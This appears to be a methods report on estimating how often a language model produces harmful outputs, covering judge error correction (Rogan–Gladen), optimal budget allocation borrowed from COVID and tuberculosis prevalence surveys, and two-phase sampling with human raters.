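# Splitting a fixed grading budget between automated judges and human raters when estimating how often a model produces harmful outputs

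## What is the harmful-output rate, and how do judges and human raters measure it?

Developers and outside evaluators often want to know what share of a language model's outputs contain harmful content, such as instructions for a crime or a confident wrong diagnosis. They usually send the model a large set of prompts and grade each output. Human raters who follow written instructions set the standard for grading, but they are slow and can cost several dollars per output. A second language model prompted to grade the outputs costs a few cents per output but makes more mistakes. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

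Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is. They can use a cheap test that sometimes errs or an expensive one that rarely does, and statisticians have worked out how to divide a survey's budget between the two. Their results should carry over to language models in some form, but applying them first requires exact definitions of the harmful-output rate and of the errors that judges and human raters make.

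### What the rate counts

The harmful-output rate is the share of outputs, drawn from a stated population of prompts and samples, that human raters following a stated protocol would label harmful. This rate is the study's estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published "attack success rates" (the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with) cannot be compared because their estimands differ. They define each rate by a criterion for success, a distribution of prompts and the conditions of the test, and changing any of these changes the rate.

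The number of samples per prompt can greatly affect the measured rate, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31 on the same Llama 2 model, because the first score came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 outputs per prompt and the second from a single output. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try produces at least one in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. When they drew 50 outputs per prompt from a smaller Llama 2 model at a very random setting, with no attack, 83% of the prompts produced a harmful output at least once.

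The harmful-output rate is the average over single outputs, and it doesn't determine the best-of-many figure, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer across many samples. If every prompt has a 2% chance of a harmful answer on each sample, about 64% of prompts will produce one within 50 samples. If 2% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, the figure stays at 2% however many samples the evaluator draws. The harmful-output rate is 2% in both cases.

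The prompts and the human protocol are equally part of the harmful-output rate's definition. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on adult dating apps, and only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of the provider's policy if the model complied. A high rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger. The rate also depends on how disputed cases are counted. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, excludes disputed answers from the denominator of its unsafe rate but keeps them in the denominator of its refusal rate. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and another 100 are disputed, the harmful-output rate is 2.2% with disputed outputs excluded from the denominator and 2.0% with them included.

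### A judge, a human rater and $5,000

A judge is a language model or classifier that labels outputs as harmful or not. For now, we treat a human rater's label as the truth, although raters also err. The judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one.

Suppose a model's true harmful-output rate is 2%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and costs $0.05 per output. A human label costs $5, so the cost ratio is 100. Ignoring the cost of generating the outputs, a budget of $5,000 buys 100,000 judge grades, 1,000 human labels, or some mixture of the two.

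Among 10,000 outputs, 200 are harmful and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless ones, which is 490. The flagged rate, meaning the share of outputs that the judge calls harmful before any correction, is therefore

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the flagged outputs are harmless. The judge's overall accuracy, 94.9%, gives little warning of this; a judge that passed everything would be right 98% of the time and would find no harm at all.

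Buying more judge grades reduces the variance of the estimated harmful-output rate but not its bias. Variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own mean over repeated samples, and its square root is the standard error. Bias is the gap between that mean and the truth. For a share p measured on n independently drawn outputs, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, so as n grows, the variance shrinks and the confidence interval narrows. With 100,000 judge grades, the flagged rate has a standard error of 0.08 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5% to 6.9%, but the true rate is about 60 standard errors below the estimate.

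Haile and Kronthaler (2025), in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates*, write the bias as

(1 − rate) × (1 − specificity) − rate × (1 − sensitivity)

that is, false alarms minus misses. In the example this is 4.9 − 0.2 = 4.7 points. When harm is rare there are many harmless outputs to raise false alarms on and few harmful ones to miss, so specificity does nearly all the damage. To bring the bias below half a point at a 2% rate, this judge would need a specificity of about 99.3%.

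The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias changes sign where the true rate equals (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). This threshold is one third for the judge in the example, which overcounts harmful outputs when the true rate is lower and undercounts them when it is higher.

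Published checks have found similar errors, often larger ones. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, had three physicians review 120 model answers to clinical questions. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, called 44% of the answers unsafe, while the physician majority called 6.7% unsafe. On a separate set chosen to contain more unsafe answers, the judge's sensitivity was 1.00 and its specificity 0.55, though the sensitivity figure rests on only six unsafe cases. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compares three smaller judges with human annotators on 194 responses. The annotators rated 15% of the responses dangerous, while the judges rated 41%, 55% and 32% dangerous. The judges flagged between 24% and 50% of the safe responses, mainly ones that acknowledged a risk and declined to give harmful advice. With these rates,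 the flagged-rate formula implies that the judges also missed between a sixth and two fifths of the dangerous responses.

A judge can also miss many harmful outputs. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026), a GPT-4o judge caught only about 22% of the Arabic responses marked unsafe.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra removes the bias. Start from the general form of the sum above:

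flagged rate = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the rate gives

flagged rate = rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the rate gives

rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. In the running example it gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 0.02, the true rate. The numerator subtracts the 5% of outputs that the judge would flag even if every output were harmless. Dividing by 0.85 then scales up the remainder, because each extra percentage point of true harm raises the flagged rate by only 0.85 percentage points.

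Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid HIV test came back positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. Correcting this figure with a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 from another study lowers it to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected women.

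The correction is undefined when sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, because the denominator is zero. The judge then flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so the flagged rate carries no information about harm. If the flagged rate falls below 1 − specificity, the corrected rate is negative. That can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the evaluator has the wrong specificity. In Afrasyab's data, a specificity of 0.55 implies false alarms on 45% of safe answers, but the judge flagged only 44% of all 120 answers, so the correction gives about −2%, while the physicians found 6.7%. The specificity on those 120 answers must have been nearer 0.60, which is well within the uncertainty of the 0.55 estimate.

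When the harmful-output rate is low, small errors in the assumed specificity change the estimate a lot. In the running example, an evaluator who assumed a specificity of 0.96 would report a rate of 3.1%, and one who assumed 0.94 would report 0.8%. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of the correct 0.90 would change the estimate only to 2.3%.

Many researchers skip the correction. Haile and Kronthaler reviewed 314 papers published in 2022 on how many people had COVID-19 antibodies, and about three quarters made no adjustment for test error. For most of those papers, the resulting bias was probably small. Among the uncorrected papers that reported both error rates, 60% had an expected bias within one percentage point, because the median specificity of the antibody tests was 99.6%. None of the judges described above has a specificity close to that, so skipping the correction biases estimates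 of a language model's harmful-output rate much more.

### What the money buys without a judge

The evaluator could also ignore the judge and spend the full $5,000 on human raters. That buys 1,000 labels, and the share that the raters call harmful is an unbiased estimate of the harmful-output rate. Its standard error is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98/1,000, or 0.44 percentage points. In a typical run, the raters find about 20 harmful outputs, and the 95% interval is roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. Halving the standard error would cost four times as much.

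Lee and colleagues point out that even perfect labels leave some uncertainty, because the rate describes the whole population of outputs, and another random thousand would contain a slightly different number of harmful ones.

Human labels alone are a much better use of the budget than judge grades alone. An estimate's mean squared error, a common measure of its total inaccuracy, is its squared bias plus its variance. By that measure, nine human labels, at $45, are as accurate as the uncorrected flagged rate from all 100,000 judge grades. Nine labels are still too few for a good evaluation, because five times out of six they would contain no harmful output. The serious alternative to human labels alone is a mixture, in which the judge grades many outputs and human labels are used to correct the flagged rate. The corrected rate also has variance, which grows when the judge's error rates are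 estimated from few labels, and a mixture is worth using only if its standard error is below 0.44 points.

### Reading a published judge–human table

An evaluator who wants to reuse a judge's published error rates will usually look for a paper that compares the judge with human raters. The comparison sorts outputs into four groups: harmful and flagged (hits), harmful and passed (misses), harmless and flagged (false alarms), and harmless and passed (correct passes). Sensitivity is hits divided by all harmful outputs, and specificity is correct passes divided by all harmless outputs, but papers do not always use those denominators.

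Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, test a method for making models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests. To check their judge, human annotators labelled 500 outputs without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge missed 3 of the 186 harmful outputs (1.6%) and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones (13.7%). Lin and colleagues give the false negative rate as "only 3/500", or 0.6%, which divides the misses by all the outputs instead of just the harmful ones.

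The choice of denominator strongly affects the corrected rate. On a population with a 2% harmful rate, this judge would flag 15.4% of outputs. An evaluator who corrected that figure using 43/500 and 3/500 as the error rates would report 7.5%, instead of the 2% that the right denominators give.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models with harmful prompts in English and Hausa, and had two experts check 270 of the judge's grades. They report a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, with 26 missed violations. But 26 is 9.6% of the entire sample of 270, so the denominator again appears to include the harmless outputs. Likewise, 3.7% of 270 is 10 false alarms, and these plus the 26 misses account for all 36 disagreements. Said and Sani do not print the four counts, but with 10 false alarms, their precision (the share of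 flagged outputs that are harmful) of 94.4% implies 167 to 170 hits. A count of 167 also reproduces their reported agreement statistic.

| | Lin and colleagues | Said and Sani (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 183 | 167 |
| Harmful, passed | 3 | 26 |
| Harmless, flagged | 43 | 10 |
| Harmless, passed | 271 | 67 |
| Share of harmful outputs missed | 1.6% | 13.5% |
| Share of harmless outputs flagged | 13.7% | 13.0% |

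Said and Sani's judge wrongly flags about the same share of harmless outputs as Lin and colleagues' judge does. The published percentages make its false alarms look rare because only 77 of the 270 outputs were harmless.

Said and Sani call their headline attack success rate of 64.8% a conservative lower bound because the judge made more false negatives than false positives. This holds for their prompts, where correcting for the judge's errors raises the figure to about 70%. But the same judge would overestimate the rate for a model that rarely produces harmful outputs. If the true rate were 2%, it would flag 14.5% of outputs, and its precision (the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful) would drop from 94% to 12%.

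A judge's error rates, even when computed correctly, may not hold on other prompts. Lin and colleagues also ran their judge on AdvBench-audio, a set of 520 harmful requests read aloud, and it flagged 0.58% of the answers from one defended model. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the 500-output check gives −15%. With a false-alarm rate of 13.7% on harmless answers, the judge would have flagged about 70 of the 520 answers, but it flagged only three. All 43 false alarms in the check were answers that opened with a refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly. The defended model probably refused flatly and so produced few answers of that kind.

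## How do disease surveys divide a fixed budget among tests?

In September 2020 the Indian state of Karnataka tested 16,416 people to find out how far COVID-19 had spread. Every participant took a rapid antigen test and a PCR test for current infection, and a blood test for antibodies from a past one. In *The burden of active infection and anti-SARS-CoV-2 IgG antibodies*, Babu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2021) estimated that 27.7% of the population had a current infection, antibodies or both.

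Three tests per person are expensive, so before the next round some of the same researchers asked how to get a more precise estimate for the money. Athreya, Babu and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19*, use optimization to decide how many people should take each combination of tests, given a budget and the tests' known prices and error rates. Dividing a grading budget between an automated judge and human raters is a simpler case of the same problem.

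### Four states and three tests

Athreya and colleagues place each person in one of four states: an active infection only (a share p₁ of people), antibodies only (p₂), both (p₃), or neither. The surveyor wants to estimate the sum of these three unknown shares, p₁ + p₂ + p₃, which is the total burden. The tests have the following properties.

| Test | Detects | Sensitivity | Specificity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
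| Rapid antigen | active infection | 0.50 | 0.975 | Rs 450 |
| PCR | active infection | 0.95 | 0.97 | Rs 1,600 |
| Antibody | past infection | 0.921 | 0.977 | Rs 300 |

A survey needs more than one test to count everyone who has or has had the virus, because an antibody test should miss someone who caught it yesterday and a PCR test should miss someone who recovered months ago. Some people must also take both tests, because otherwise the surveyor can't tell how many would test positive on both.

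A design lists how many people take each combination of tests. Three tests allow seven combinations, from a single test to all three, and each combination costs the sum of its tests' prices. Athreya and colleagues multiply the probabilities of individual results to get the probability of a set of results for a person in a given state. If a person has both an active infection and antibodies, the probability that the rapid test and the antibody test are both positive is 0.50 × 0.921, or 0.46. For someone with neither, the probability of two false positives is 0.025 × 0.023, or about 1 in 1,700.

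### How much information a result carries

To compare designs, the surveyor needs a measure of how much each result helps to pin down the unknown shares. Statisticians use Fisher information. Take a single unknown rate and a test that comes back positive with probability q. The general formula for yes/no results, which appears in *A Pessimistic Approximation for the Fisher Information Measure* (2015), then simplifies to

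information = (change in q per unit change in the rate)² / (q × (1 − q))

The numerator is large when the result depends strongly on the rate. The denominator is the variance of a single result, so noisy results carry less information. For a perfect test, q equals the rate, the numerator is 1 and the information is 1/(rate × (1 − rate)). The information is smallest at a rate of 50%, as the lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) point out, and grows as the rate approaches 0 or 1.

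*Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows that information from independent results adds up. In a large sample, the variance of the best available estimate is 1 divided by the total information. A hundred results that carry 10 units each give a variance of 1/1,000, or a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

Suppose the surveyor only wants to know what share of people have an active infection, and the true share is 11%. A perfect test would provide 10.2 units of information per person. A PCR test provides 7.4 and a rapid test 3.2, mainly because the rapid test misses half of all infections. But the rapid test is so much cheaper that Rs 1,000 buys 7.0 units of information from rapid tests and only 4.6 from PCR tests. PCR is better value when its price falls below about Rs 1,050.

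### Budget shares that minimize the variance

The total burden has three unknown parts, so one number can't describe the information in a set of results. An antibody test, for example, gives information about the sum p₂ + p₃ but none about how that sum divides. With three unknowns, Fisher information becomes a 3 × 3 matrix. For a combination of tests t, the entry in row i and column j of the matrix Iₜ is

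Σ [q(y|i) − q(y|4)] × [q(y|j) − q(y|4)] / P(y)

The sum runs over every possible set of results y. The probability of those results is q(y|i) for a person in state i, and P(y) is the probability of the same results for a randomly chosen person. State 4 means neither infection nor antibodies. Each difference shows how fast P(y) changes as people move from state 4 to another state, so it plays the same role as the change in q in the simpler formula.

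If wₜ people take combination t, the variance of the estimated total burden is approximately

variance = uᵀ (Σ wₜ Iₜ)⁻¹ u

where u = (1, 1, 1), because the burden adds up the three shares with equal weight. The power −1 inverts the matrix, which corresponds to dividing 1 by the total information when there is a single unknown.

Now let C be the budget, cₜ the price of combination t and vₜ the share of the budget that goes to it. That share pays for vₜC/cₜ people, so

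variance = (1/C) × uᵀ (Σ vₜ Iₜ / cₜ)⁻¹ u

In Athreya and colleagues' Theorem 1, the best design minimizes everything to the right of the multiplication sign. The budget, C, doesn't appear there, so the best shares are the same whatever its size. Doubling the budget doubles the number of people in each group and halves the variance. The formula also divides each information matrix by its price, so a very informative combination can still be poor value.

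The function is convex, so a computer search cannot get stuck at a false minimum. At the best design, the last rupee spent on each combination in use lowers the variance by the same amount, and a rupee spent on any other combination would lower it by no more.

Statisticians call a design of this kind c-optimal, after the vector c of weights in the sum that the survey estimates (Athreya and colleagues' u). Dette and Holland-Letz (2009), in *A geometric characterization of c-optimal designs for heteroscedastic regression*, define it as the design that minimizes the variance of the estimate of one such sum. Other criteria suit surveys that estimate several quantities at once. They also stress that the optimum is local. The information depends on the infection rates, which the survey is meant to measure, so the surveyor has to start from a guess at them.

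### When the accurate test is worth its price

In their main example, Athreya and colleagues guess that 10% of people have an active infection only, 30% have antibodies only and 1% have both, for a total burden of 41%. They set the budget at Rs 10 million, fix the prices of the rapid and antibody tests, and vary the price of PCR. The last column below shows the result of their variance formula for each design.

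| PCR price | Antibody test only | Rapid + antibody | PCR + antibody | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rs 1,600 | 521 people | 13,125 people | 0 | 0.59 points |
| Rs 1,000 | 8,000 people | 0 | 5,846 people | 0.58 points |
| Rs 100 | 0 | 0 | 25,000 people | 0.35 points |

If PCR, the most accurate test for active infection, costs Rs 1,600, nobody should take it. At Rs 1,000, it replaces the rapid test completely, which fits the switching price of about Rs 1,050 in the simplified calculation above, and at Rs 100 everyone should take it.

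In the middle row, 8,000 people take only the antibody test. PCR is accurate enough that testing 5,846 people gives a fairly good estimate of active infection. After that, spending Rs 1,300 on four more antibody tests helps more than spending it on one more pair of PCR and antibody tests. The rapid test is noisier, so when PCR costs Rs 1,600, nearly everyone has to take both the rapid test and the antibody test.

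The designs in the first two rows are completely different, but their standard errors are nearly the same. Near the switching price, the cheap test and the accurate one are almost equally good value, so a surveyor who picked the wrong one would lose little precision. Giving everyone all three tests would be much worse. At the original prices, that costs Rs 2,350 per person, so the budget covers 4,255 people. Even if the three tests together never erred, the standard error would be 0.75 points, and matching the best design's standard error would take about 60% more money.

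Athreya and colleagues suggest that a price of Rs 100 might come from pooling, where a laboratory tests a mixture of samples from several people. *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (2025) uses the same kind of information matrix to choose pool sizes when tests can give wrong results and the budget is limited.

### Designing for the worst case

A surveyor who can't settle on one set of infection rates may still be able to give a plausible range. Theorem 2 concerns the worst-case design, which minimizes the highest variance that any rates in that range could produce. Athreya and colleagues describe the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the budget shares to minimize the variance and an imaginary opponent chooses the infection rates to maximize it. The game has an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own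 choice, and the first player's equilibrium shares are the worst-case design.

The proof that an equilibrium exists relies on the variance being convex in the budget shares and concave in the infection rates, and on the sets of choices being closed and bounded.

In an example where a PCR test costs Rs 100, Athreya and colleagues let the share of people with only an active infection range from 1% to 15%, the share with only antibodies from 10% to 50%, and the share with both from 0% to 2%. The least favorable rates in these ranges are close to 6%, 45% and 0%, respectively. The worst-case design gives 24,371 people both the PCR and antibody tests and another 838 people the antibody test alone. For simplicity, the Karnataka team decided to give everyone both tests in the next round. Athreya and colleagues calculate that this raised the worst-case variance by a factor of only 1.0023.

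### Dividing the budget between groups

Karnataka has 30 districts with very different infection rates, so the surveyor also has to decide how much to spend in each. Suppose district d contains a share n_d of the population, and let a_d be the variance that one rupee would buy there under the best design for that district. If the district receives C_d rupees, the variance of the statewide estimate is

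Σ n_d² × a_d / C_d

By Theorem 3, this is smallest when C_d is proportional to n_d × √a_d, the district's size times its standard error for a given budget. A district gets more money if it has more people or if its burden is harder to measure. If the surveyor doesn't know how the districts differ and uses the same worst-case design in each, the money is divided in proportion to population.

Theorem 4 applies the same rule to groups in which the tests have different error rates. Babu and colleagues found that the rapid test caught 68% of infections in people with symptoms and 47% in people without. Athreya and colleagues assume that 10% of the population has symptoms and use the original prices again. The best design spends about 9% of the budget on people with symptoms, slightly less than their share of the population, because the rapid test works better on them and so makes their burden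 easier to estimate.

A smaller share of people with symptoms take the rapid test, even though it works better for them. Everyone without symptoms takes both the rapid and antibody tests, but 300 of the 1,346 people with symptoms take only the antibody test. Because the rapid test already measures active infection well in people with symptoms, some of the money is better spent improving the estimate of past infection.

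### Known error rates and independent errors

These designs assume that the surveyor knows each test's sensitivity and specificity, and that the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among people with the same true state, an error on one test does not make errors on the others more or less likely. Athreya and colleagues write that "the assumption of independence is a strong one". For example, people with symptoms may get tested earlier, while they are still infectious, which could make several of their results more reliable together.

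The other assumption caused trouble in Karnataka's second round, in early 2021. Padma, Dinesh and colleagues (2021), in *Second round statewide sentinel-based population survey*, enrolled 41,228 people and again assumed that the antibody test had a sensitivity of 0.921. They estimated a total burden of 15.6% (95% interval 14.8% to 16.4%). The first round had found 27.7% about five months earlier, and the share of people who have ever caught a virus doesn't fall that much in five months.

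Antibody levels had dropped in many people who had recovered. When the team retested people who had been positive in the first round, only 144 of 370 valid antibody tests (38.9%) were positive. Using that figure as the sensitivity raises the estimated burden to 35.8%. Padma and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because the retests took place about two months after the survey, which gave antibodies more time to fade. Some of the people retested may also have been false positives in the first round. Even so, a wrong sensitivity may have shifted the estimate by up to 20 points, while the survey's margin of sampling error was less than one point.

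The assumed specificity of the PCR test doesn't fit the data either. A specificity of 97% implies about 1,200 false positives among the 39,779 valid PCR results, but only 187 were positive, so the specificity must have been at least 99.5%. Because the team corrected for false positives that hadn't occurred, their estimate of active infection came out at 0.0%.

### When the error rates are uncertain

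Wang, Dendukuri and colleagues (2017), in *Taking Costs and Diagnostic Test Accuracy into Account when Designing Prevalence Studies*, account for uncertainty about the tests' error rates when designing a survey. They plan a survey of tuberculosis among children in a South African hospital, where no test is close to perfect. Culturing bacteria from sputum is the cheapest option, at $5.12 per child. It almost never gives a false positive, but finds only about 60% of cases. The other options are a molecular sputum test called Xpert ($14.93), a chest X-ray ($14.43) and a skin test ($10.06).

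Wang and colleagues give each error rate a probability distribution rather than a fixed value. The sensitivity of culture, for example, probably lies between 0.46 and 0.76. They compare 11 combinations of tests and ask how many children a survey would need with each one to get a 95% interval 10 percentage points wide. Every child in a given survey takes the same tests.

No single test reaches that precision, even with 100,000 children. If 18% of children test positive by culture and none of the positives are false, a sensitivity of 0.76 implies that 24% have tuberculosis, while 0.46 implies 39%. Testing more children makes the 18% estimate more precise but doesn't narrow the 24–39% range.

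Extra tests help because the pattern of agreement between them contains information about their error rates. If the interval has to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, culture plus X-ray requires 4,356 children and costs $85,160. Adding the skin test raises the price per child by half, but cuts the number of children to 1,070 and the total cost to $31,683. More tests don't always save money, though: under a criterion based on the average width of the interval, Xpert, X-ray and skin test together need about 1,000 fewer children than culture and X-ray, but cost about $3,000 more.

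If culture were known to have a sensitivity of exactly 0.60 and no false positives, testing about 1,070 children with culture alone would be enough, whatever the true rate of tuberculosis, and the survey would cost about $5,500. Most of the $31,683 is therefore needed because the tests' error rates are uncertain.

Wang and colleagues still assume conditional independence. They never combine culture with Xpert, because both test the same sputum for bacteria and tend to miss the same children.

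### A judge with known error rates

An evaluator estimating a model's harmful-output rate has only one unknown to estimate, compared with three in the Karnataka survey. Suppose the judge's error rates are known and human labels are perfect. The evaluator can send each output to the judge, to a human rater, or to both.

In the running example, the true rate is 2%, so a human label carries 1/(0.02 × 0.98) = 51.0 units of information. For the judge, the flagged rate is 0.067, and it rises by 0.85 points for every extra point of harm. A judge grade therefore carries

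0.85² / (0.067 × 0.933) = 11.6 units

Because the human label is always right, also sending the output to the automated judge adds no information.

| Grader | Information per output | Price | Information per dollar | Standard error for $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 11.6 | $0.05 | 231 | 0.09 points |
| Human rater | 51.0 | $5.00 | 10.2 | 0.44 points |
| Both | 51.0 | $5.05 | 10.1 | 0.44 points |

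With only one unknown, the information matrix is a single number, and total information is the sum of the information from the judge and human raters. Moving a dollar from the judge to human raters therefore loses about 221 units of information, however the rest of the budget is divided. Splitting the $5,000 budget evenly would give a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for spending it all on the judge. About $220 of judge grades would give the same precision as $5,000 of human labels.

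This is the simplest case of a result Gustav Elfving proved in 1952. Bartroff (2011), in *A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation*, explains that in a linear regression with k unknowns, a c-optimal design needs at most k kinds of observation, so with one unknown it needs only one. Mixing tests made sense in Karnataka because swabs and blood samples measure different things, but a judge and a human rater measure the same rate.

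A human label carries 4.4 times as much information as a judge grade, so the judge is the better buy if it costs less than about $1.13 per output, which is 1/4.4 of the price of a human label. At a higher price, the whole budget would go to human raters.

The break-even ratio also depends on the true rate, which the evaluator has to guess.

| True harmful-output rate | Information per human label | Information per judge grade | Ratio |
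|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 15.0 | 67 |
| 2% | 51.0 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

When harm is very rare, a human label gives far more information than a judge label, because human raters, assumed to be perfect, almost never flag anything, while the judge still flags 5% of harmless outputs. If a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge label, human labels become the better buy once the true rate is below about 1 in 1,500. This threshold is rough, because at that rate 1,000 human labels would contain less than one harmful output on average, and the variance formula is unreliable for so few.

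An evaluator who knows only that the rate is between 0% and 5%, and who plans for the worst case, would still choose the judge. Both graders' estimates have their largest variance at 5%, where spending $5,000 on the judge gives a standard error of 0.11 percentage points and spending it on human raters gives 0.69.

Applying Theorem 3 can improve the estimate if the prompts fall into groups with different rates. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary, with a harmful-output rate of 0.5%, and 10% are sensitive, with a rate of 15.5%. The overall rate is again 2%. With human raters alone, the best allocation puts 36% of the budget into the sensitive prompts and reduces the standard error from 0.44 to 0.32 percentage points. With the judge alone, it puts 16% into them, and the standard error stays at about 0.09. The judge's false alarms add similar noise in both groups, so treating the groups differently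 helps less.

At these prices, even a poor judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 but flagging 54% of harmless outputs, would be slightly better value than human raters, as long as the evaluator knew both rates exactly. The Rogan–Gladen correction would remove the bias, and 100,000 grades would average out the noise.

In the running example, the evaluator therefore needs no human raters if the judge's error rates are already known, but they must be known very precisely. An error of about 0.0008 in the judge's assumed specificity would shift the corrected rate by one standard error, and checking the specificity that closely takes human labels.

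## How should the budget be split when the judge's error rates must be estimated?

Measuring the judge's specificity to within 0.0008 would take about 74,000 human labels on harmless outputs, which would cost about $370,000. An evaluator with $5,000 can buy at most 1,000 labels, and the same budget has to cover the judge's grades. The best split was to spend everything on the judge when the error rates were known, but when the evaluator has to estimate them, about 95% of the budget should go to human raters.

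### Grading many outputs and labelling some of them

The evaluator draws N outputs at random and sends them all to the judge, then sends m of them, chosen at random, to human raters as well. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling. Tenenbein introduced it for yes/no classifications in 1970. *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data* (Erdem, 1984) restates his results and extends them to a third grader.

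Suppose the judge grades 5,134 outputs, flags 344 and passes 4,790. Human raters label 949 of them, including 64 that the judge flagged and 885 that it passed. They find 17 harmful outputs among the 64 and 2 among the 885. The estimated harmful-output rate is

(344/5,134) × (17/64) + (4,790/5,134) × (2/885) = 0.0178 + 0.0021 = 0.020

The evaluator uses the judge's grades to count the outputs in each group and the human labels to estimate what share of each group is harmful, so they don't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity beforehand. Because the labelled outputs are chosen at random from the sample, the judge's mistakes don't bias the estimated rate of harmful outputs when the samples are large.

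On average, 949 labels include only about two harmful outputs that the judge passed. About 15% of the time they include none, and the estimate then comes out near 1.8%. The variance formulas below are large-sample approximations, so with counts this small, they are only roughly right at a rate of 2%.

### How much the judge's verdicts are worth

For large samples, the variance of the two-phase estimate is

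variance = rate × (1 − rate) × [(1 − K)/m + K/N]

Here K is the squared correlation between judge verdicts and human labels, which Erdem calls the judge's reliability coefficient. It is the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's verdicts can predict. That share averages out over all N outputs, while the rest averages out over only the m labelled ones. A useless judge (K = 0) therefore gives the same variance as m human labels with no judge, and a perfect judge (K = 1) gives the same variance as N human labels.

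In terms of the judge's error rates,

K = rate × (1 − rate) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate))

In the running example, K is 0.0196 × 0.7225/0.0625, or 0.23. When harm is rare, K is close to the judge's sensitivity multiplied by its precision, which here is 0.90 × 0.27, or 0.24. K is low because most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

How often the judge agrees with the human raters is a poor guide to K. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can have a K of zero at any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%, even if its flagged rate equals the true rate. For example, a judge that flagged 2% of outputs at random would agree with the raters 96% of the time, more often than the judge in the running example does, but its verdicts would carry no information about which outputs are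 harmful.

K also changes with the harmful-output rate, so an evaluator can't simply copy it from a published comparison. The judge that Lin and colleagues checked had a K of 0.68 on their sample of 500 outputs, 37% of which were harmful. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a 2% rate, its K would be 0.11.

Could a cleverer estimator do better with the same data? Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the lowest large-sample variance that any regular estimator can reach when the labelled outputs are a random subset. In this report's terms, their expression is

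(1/N) × rate × (1 − rate) × [A + (N/m) × B] / (flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate))

where

A = rate × (1 − rate) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

B = rate × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − rate) × specificity × (1 − specificity)

The variance of the judge's verdicts, flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate), is the sum of two parts. A comes from real differences between harmful and harmless outputs, and B comes from the judge's errors. A is a fraction K of the total and B is the remaining 1 − K, so the expression reduces to the two-phase formula. The two-phase estimate is therefore as precise as the data allow.

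### The square-root rule

Let j be the price of a judge grade and h the price of a human label. One more dollar spent on human labels lowers the bracket in the variance formula by (1 − K)/(h × m²). Spending it on judge grades lowers the bracket by K/(j × N²). As in the Karnataka survey, the last unit of money should do equal good wherever it goes. Setting the two expressions equal gives the best share of outputs to label:

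m/N = √[(1 − K)/K × j/h]

In the running example, this is the square root of 3.41 × 0.01, or 0.185. The $5,000 then pays for 5,134 judge grades ($257) and 949 human labels ($4,743). The standard error is 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.44 when the whole budget is spent on human labels, which is a 14% reduction in variance.

The gain depends mostly on the judge's specificity. The table uses the same prices and the same 2% rate.

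| Sensitivity | Specificity | K | Judge grades | Human labels | Standard error | Variance saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 5,134 | 949 | 0.41 points | 14% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 5,806 | 942 | 0.40 points | 18% |
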